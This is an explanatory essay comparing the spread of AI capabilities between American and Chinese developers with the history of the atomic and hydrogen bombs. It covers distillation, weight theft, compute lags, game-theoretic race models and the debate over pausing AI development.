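The most direct test of how much distillation helps would be to train the same model twice, with and without a rival's outputs. According to CNAS, nobody has done this for a leading Chinese model because outsiders lack the original model, its training data and the distilled data, and a single run at full scale would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS recommends more experiments at smaller scales, which are affordable, but their results may not carry over to large models.

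Developers' own records would be more informative. Dated experiment logs could show whether DeepSeek had the main steps of R1 working before September 2024 or started on them only after seeing o1. A list of its training data sources would show how much came from other models. American companies could combine their access logs to see what each follower requested and when, then compare those requests with the skills that improved in that follower's next model. So far, privacy promises to customers and uncertainty about competition law have discouraged them from sharing such data.

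Models that a company announces but withholds offer another test, because rivals learn that a capability is possible but have no outputs to copy. Three months after Claude Mythos Preview was announced this way in April 2026, Kimi K3 was still far behind it in cyber skills, as one would expect if followers need the leader's outputs. But three months is less than the usual lag, and rivals had more than the demonstration to work from. OpenAI also released GPT-5.5 in April, with a similar jump in cyber ability, and rivals could pay to use it, although its public version blocks some cyber requests. A cleaner test would need a skill that only the withheld model had, and enough time to see how long others took to match it.

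## Arguments from the bomb cases to AI rivals and an AI pause

The measured lags do not show why AI followers stay close to the leaders, so writers on AI have looked to the history of the bomb for an explanation. Some conclude that the leader must guard its secrets far better, while others think rivals would catch up anyway. They also disagree about whether the leader can safely pause.

### Secrets and scale

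Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that American companies could be years ahead of Chinese ones if they protected their model weights and algorithmic secrets, but that they were protecting neither. He compared losing the weights of a sufficiently advanced model to Nazi Germany getting a copy of each bomb that Los Alamos built. He thought the weights of 2024 mattered less, because they were of little use to a thief without the recipe. He expected the main ideas behind the next generation of AI to leak to China within 12 to 24 months, and thought protecting such secrets could be as valuable as having 10 to 100 times as much compute.

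The Institute for Progress estimated that a 16-fold advantage in compute gives a lead of about 13 months. At that rate, a 10-fold advantage gives about 11 months and a 100-fold advantage about 22. Most estimates for 2026 put Chinese models only four to eight months behind, even though their developers also had much less compute. The short lag means either that the Chinese developers had obtained most of the secrets, by theft or otherwise, or that the secrets were worth less than Aschenbrenner thought, but it doesn't show which.

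One of his examples points towards the second explanation. He listed reinforcement learning among the methods American companies needed to guard, but DeepSeek built R1 with a reinforcement learning technique it had published before OpenAI released o1. This doesn't rule out leaks of other methods.

How much a spy can help also depends on what drives progress. According to the scaling hypothesis, developers can build far more capable AI with existing methods if they use enough compute. If so, a stolen idea helps a rival little, because the rival still lacks the chips. If progress depends on a few abstract insights, a spy can memorise them. Engineering detail falls between these extremes, because it takes up more pages but can still be stolen. Soviet intelligence, for example, received plans of the Oak Ridge plant from an engineer called Russell McNutt.

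In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) calculates that about 80% of the Manhattan Project's money went to the factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and about 8% to Los Alamos and other research. But he points out that these shares understate the importance of the science, since no country could have found many more first-rate physicists at any price.

Aschenbrenner's main historical example concerns graphite, one of the two materials physicists considered for slowing neutrons in a reactor. In 1940 Leo Szilard and others persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite would work. Early the next year the German physicist Walther Bothe wrongly concluded that it would not, and the German project relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Aschenbrenner writes that this mistake doomed the German bomb.

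Ord's account makes Fermi's silence look less decisive. Soviet physicists had measured graphite correctly and in 1940 published the result in an American journal, where the Germans apparently missed it. They might have missed Fermi's paper too, though his name would have attracted more attention. The German project also used an inefficient reactor layout until early 1945 and never had as much political support as the American project.

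Ord is also less hopeful than Aschenbrenner about keeping secrets. He estimates that even a developer with security as tight as at Los Alamos would keep its key ideas secret for only roughly two months to two years. Rivals would then be so close behind that the leader would have almost no time to make a powerful AI safe after building it, so he wants safety research to proceed alongside development. He accepts that Soviet spying may have succeeded for unusual reasons, including the number of Western communists. A spy in an AI company might act for money or out of national loyalty, and some software engineers oppose secrecy on principle, but nobody knows whether these motives would lead to a spy like Fuchs.

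### Whether a demonstration is enough

Ord calls the feasibility of the bomb one of the most important secrets, although it amounted to a single bit of information. Before Hiroshima, a government had to commit money without knowing whether any affordable amount would be enough. In an invented example, a bomb is worth $30 billion to a government and costs $10 billion to develop. If the government thinks the chance of success is one in four, the expected value is only $7.5 billion, so it should not fund the project. After a demonstration, the project is clearly worth paying for.

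A demonstration can also help scientists find the method. Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret, and over the next five years only one other physicist, Lev Landau, is known to have had the idea. After the news of fission in January 1939, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer each thought of it within about a week.

Soviet reactor research offers a similar example. In 1940 Soviet physicists concluded that a reactor would need enriched uranium, because they had considered only uniform mixtures of uranium and the material that slows the neutrons. In 1943 intelligence reports told them that the British and Americans were working on reactors with natural uranium. The Soviet physicists then tried other arrangements and almost immediately found one that worked, with separate lumps of uranium in a lattice. The reports were secret, but they helped the physicists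 by showing that a solution existed.

Even simple ideas could go unnoticed for years when nobody had shown that they worked. The American project ran for about two years before it considered a fast-neutron uranium bomb, and it did so then because the British suggested it. Wartime teams in three countries gave up on the centrifuge, although it needed only minor changes to existing engineering and later became the most efficient way to enrich uranium.

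Trying to hide a secret can reveal it. Windows on Theory's *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* notes that physicists in Germany and Japan, like Flerov in the Soviet Union, drew conclusions from their American colleagues' silence. The first edition of the Smyth Report mentioned reactor poisoning, a build-up of material that absorbs neutrons and can shut a reactor down. The Americans cut the sentence from the second edition, and Soviet readers who compared the two line by line realised that the problem was important. An AI company that suddenly stops publishing on a subject similarly risks revealing that the subject is important.

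These examples show that a demonstration can save a capable follower a long search, but Ord does not claim that a demonstration is enough on its own. The Soviet physicists who worked out the lattice in 1943 still had almost no uranium for it.

### Where the comparison holds

A country that steals a model's weights doesn't need a factory to turn them into a working model. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe make the same point about stolen cyberweapon code in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). But a rival with a ninth of the leader's compute could run only about a ninth as many copies of the model. That would matter most in the case that worries Aschenbrenner most, in which China steals a model that can do AI research and uses it to develop a successor.

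Advanced chips, like uranium, are scarce and easier to control than information. They may be even easier to control than uranium was, because a country can look for new ore but cannot easily build a leading chip factory. Ord thinks Western control of uranium could not have lasted, since low-grade ore was plentiful. On the other hand, a developer can rent chips abroad and reuse them for its next model, while a bomb destroys its plutonium.

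A shortage of chips also has a more gradual effect than a shortage of plutonium. A country with half the plutonium it needs can't build a bomb, but a developer with half the compute can train a weaker model, or wait for better methods and train an equally good one later. Secrets can make up for some of the shortage. Aschenbrenner estimated that export controls perhaps tripled the cost of compute for Chinese companies, and complained that American companies were leaking secrets worth about as much.

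People agree less about whether AI has one hard part that a government could guard. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, an online essay, compares AI to industries such as electricity and aerospace. A commenter replied that those industries have no such part, but that AI's might be its weights and most efficient training methods. If so, AI would be harder to guard than the bomb was, because its hard part would be information that people can copy, while the bomb's was fissile material.

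A rival can also learn about an AI model by querying it, which has no real equivalent in the bomb cases. Chemists could learn something about a bomb from its fallout if they collected it in time, but they could not query the bomb itself. The leader can limit what customers see or withdraw the model, but it cannot take back answers that a rival has already saved.

Research judgement is harder to steal. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, says that a good doctoral adviser senses almost at once whether a problem is worth pursuing, and that students slowly acquire the same "taste". Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, reported that advanced doctoral students at Berkeley had much better taste than beginners, and that professors had better taste than both. Neither observation shows how much better researchers' taste is at the best AI company than at the second best, which is what matters to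 a follower a few months behind.

Aschenbrenner thinks the most valuable knowledge is compact. Several people at trading firms told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could eliminate their employer's advantage, and he believes many AI secrets could be passed on just as quickly. He also fears that rivals could simply hire the people who know them. Lohn puts more weight on experience, citing the machines that print the most advanced chips. Such a machine is difficult to build even with stolen designs, and keeping it running takes decades of accumulated knowledge. They may both be right, since Aschenbrenner is describing ideas for training a model and Lohn is describing precision machinery, and a country that stole the ideas could still lack the chips.

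Catching up in AI also differs from catching up on the bomb because the AI frontier keeps moving. China's bomb was a powerful weapon in 1964 even though the United States had built one 19 years earlier. An AI model that far behind could not compete. Stolen model weights go out of date as the leader releases better models, so a thief would have to keep stealing or learn to improve the models itself. If the leader paused, the stolen weights would stay current for as long as the pause lasted.

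### How long a pause would last before a rival caught up

Suppose a rival is L months behind when the leader stops. With nothing new to copy, the rival advances at a fraction s of the leader's former pace, so it reaches the level where the leader stopped after L/s months. The values in the table are invented.

| Lag when the pause begins | Months to catch up at s = 1 | At s = 0.5 | At s = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
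| 4 months | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 8 months | 8 | 16 | 32 |

Nobody has measured s. The estimate that China's lag would double without distillation does not give the value of s, because it describes the size of a gap rather than a rate of progress.

A pause might not lower s much at first. A rival four months behind can keep querying the models the leader released in those four months, so it has nearly as much to copy as before until it catches up. Before then, its pace would fall mainly if the leader also withdrew access to its models, or if the pause cut off something else the rival relied on, such as new research papers.

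Passing the leader's frozen level differs from reaching it because the rival would no longer have a leader to copy. Suppose the rival catches up four months into a 12-month pause and then slows to a quarter of its earlier pace. By the end of the pause, it would be ahead by two months of progress at the earlier pace. If it did not slow down, it would be ahead by eight months.

The bomb cases provide little evidence about this second stage, because the leader never stopped and each follower's first aim was to match a weapon that already existed. The Soviet bomb of 1951 was smaller and more powerful than the American design it replaced, so a follower can improve on what it has copied. But American designers had made advances too, so the 1951 bomb does not show that the Soviet Union could have taken the lead.

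Unreleased models give the leader more time. Suppose the leader's unreleased models are two months of progress ahead of its public ones. At the same invented rates, the rival needs four months to reach the public level and another eight to match the unreleased models, or 12 months in all. The leader would lose much of this advantage if it released those models during the pause. Theft of the weights could remove the whole advantage at once, so security is especially important during a pause.

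### An American debate about holding back

American officials had a similar argument over the hydrogen bomb in 1949. After the first Soviet atomic test, the General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists led by Oppenheimer that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, recommended against an all-out programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Six of the eight members present wrote that the world would be better off if nobody showed that such a weapon was feasible. Oppenheimer later said they had believed that American restraint would make the Soviets less likely to try, and less likely to succeed if they did.

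The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the United States would be in an intolerable position if an enemy had the hydrogen bomb and it did not. Truman agreed. Isidor Rabi, a physicist on the committee, never forgave Truman for announcing the bomb to the world before anyone knew how to make one.

Later evidence from the Soviet side gives each view some support. The Soviet government ordered its own hydrogen bomb within a month of Truman's announcement, and the American test of March 1954 helped Soviet designers find the two-stage method, so American restraint might have slowed them. But Sakharov had proposed the layer cake design in 1948, before Truman's decision. If the Soviets had built it while the United States held back, they might have led in fusion weapons for a time. Since the United States did not hold back, the episode does not show what a rival does when the leader stops.

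### Whether a narrow lead is more dangerous

Warnings about spying usually assume that a close race is a dangerous one. Mathematical models of such races disagree about this.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, assume that the first powerful AI will transform the world and that each team can go faster by skimping on safety. They find that disaster can become more likely when there are more teams, when the teams are more hostile to each other, and when they know more about each other. The danger is greatest when the teams know their relative positions and the leader is only slightly ahead.

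A simple model of a race between two teams shows why. Each team's speed is its skill minus the care it takes. Its care, c, is also its chance of avoiding a disaster if it wins. A team scores 1 for winning safely, 1 − e if its rival wins safely, and 0 for a disaster, so e measures hostility between the teams. The leader's skill exceeds its rival's by d.

To overtake, the follower must take less care than c − d, so it can expect a score of almost c − d. If it lets the leader win, it expects c(1 − e). The follower therefore does better by overtaking when c is greater than d/e, so the leader must keep its level of care at or below d/e to avoid being overtaken. If e is 0.5 and d is 0.4, the leader's level of care can be at most 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster. If spying halves the lead, that limit falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises to 60%.

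Stafford and colleagues reach a different result for some races. In their model, two states gain knowledge of a technology over time and can either deploy it now or wait until they understand it better. Deploying the most powerful version a state can build is riskier than deploying one it understands well, and the risk disappears at the highest level of knowledge. A disaster harms both states and is worse for each than losing. A trailing state can still win if it deploys first and is lucky.

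Suppose a laggard expects certain defeat if it waits. If it deploys at once, it has a 40% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 50% chance of failing and then losing. If a disaster counts as a loss of 1 and defeat as a loss of e, deploying at once has an expected loss of 0.1 + 0.5e, which is smaller than the loss from waiting whenever e is above 0.2. If the laggard caught up, waiting would give it a better chance of winning, and it could deploy an equally powerful version with less risk. A close race can therefore be safer than an unequal one when hostility is high and the laggard's technology is good enough to win.

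The laggard does not gamble if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if it is hopelessly far behind. In those cases, catching up makes the race more dangerous, as Armstrong and colleagues would expect. In the simple race above, a follower that catches up gains only a better chance of winning by cutting corners, whereas in Stafford and colleagues' model it also learns how to deploy the technology more safely.

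Theft may not bring that understanding. A rival might come to understand an AI system's dangers from stolen research records, but stolen weights would provide the system's abilities without the experience of making it. The more pessimistic model is probably the better guide to a theft of weights.

Later work also qualifies the finding that information is dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that rivals compete less if they discover they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they discover they are close. On balance, public knowledge of everyone's capabilities is safer than private knowledge, except in races where a small advantage nearly decides the winner. Knowledge of AI developers' capabilities is partly public, because outsiders test released models but not the ones companies keep back.

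All of these models leave out moves that a real rival might make. A government that feared losing could sabotage the leading project, cut off its supplies or go to war. The Allies, for example, repeatedly sabotaged the Norwegian plant that supplied heavy water to the German project. Leaving out one such move can reverse the policy conclusion drawn from a model, although forecasting would be difficult without incomplete models.

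Rivals can also make deals. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being first are high, whether the pact can prevent a race depends on how far the laggard is behind the leader. Spying could make such deals harder to reach. The discovery in 1946 that Alan Nunn May had spied for Moscow may have reduced the chance of international control of nuclear weapons.

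### The dispute over a pause

Opponents of a pause can accept that followers learn a great deal from the leader, but reply that a rival four months behind already has most of what it needs, including models to query, published research and skilled people of its own. The rival might catch up before the leader's safety researchers had finished much work, forcing the leader to restart in a closer and more dangerous race. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin to make AI safe, while one or two months would leave none.

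*Reflections on Making the Atomic Bomb* predicts that pauses will make little difference in the long term and warns that they could lead several companies or countries to reach the same capability at about the same time. It suggests that without the Manhattan Project the bomb would have come several years later, probably to more than one country at once. Soviet history gives some reason to doubt that countries would have got it together, because Stalin did not order a crash programme until after Hiroshima. Without that demonstration, other countries might have started at different times and finished years apart.

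Supporters of a pause can use the argument about leads in their own favor. A lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses some of it, and a pause is one way to do so. Aschenbrenner himself gives the example of taking an extra six months for safety research, though he would save those months for when AI was rapidly improving itself. On this view the dispute is partly about timing, because a company that waits for a better moment may find that its rivals have already caught up.

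Supporters of a pause can also point out that the leader can partly control how fast its rivals catch up. It can restrict access to its models, protect their weights and keep its best ones unreleased. A rival that reached the level where the leader paused would have to make the next advance by itself, and it might not be in a hurry. Lohn testified that American companies are racing to build the most capable AI at any cost, while China is trying to spread cheaper models that are good enough for many uses. If he is right, China would have less reason to spend heavily on passing a leader that had stopped, although a chance to lead the world in AI might change its priorities.

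A joint pause would avoid much of this problem. If every rival stopped, s would be zero and nobody would catch up. But each would need a way to check that the others were not still training models in secret.
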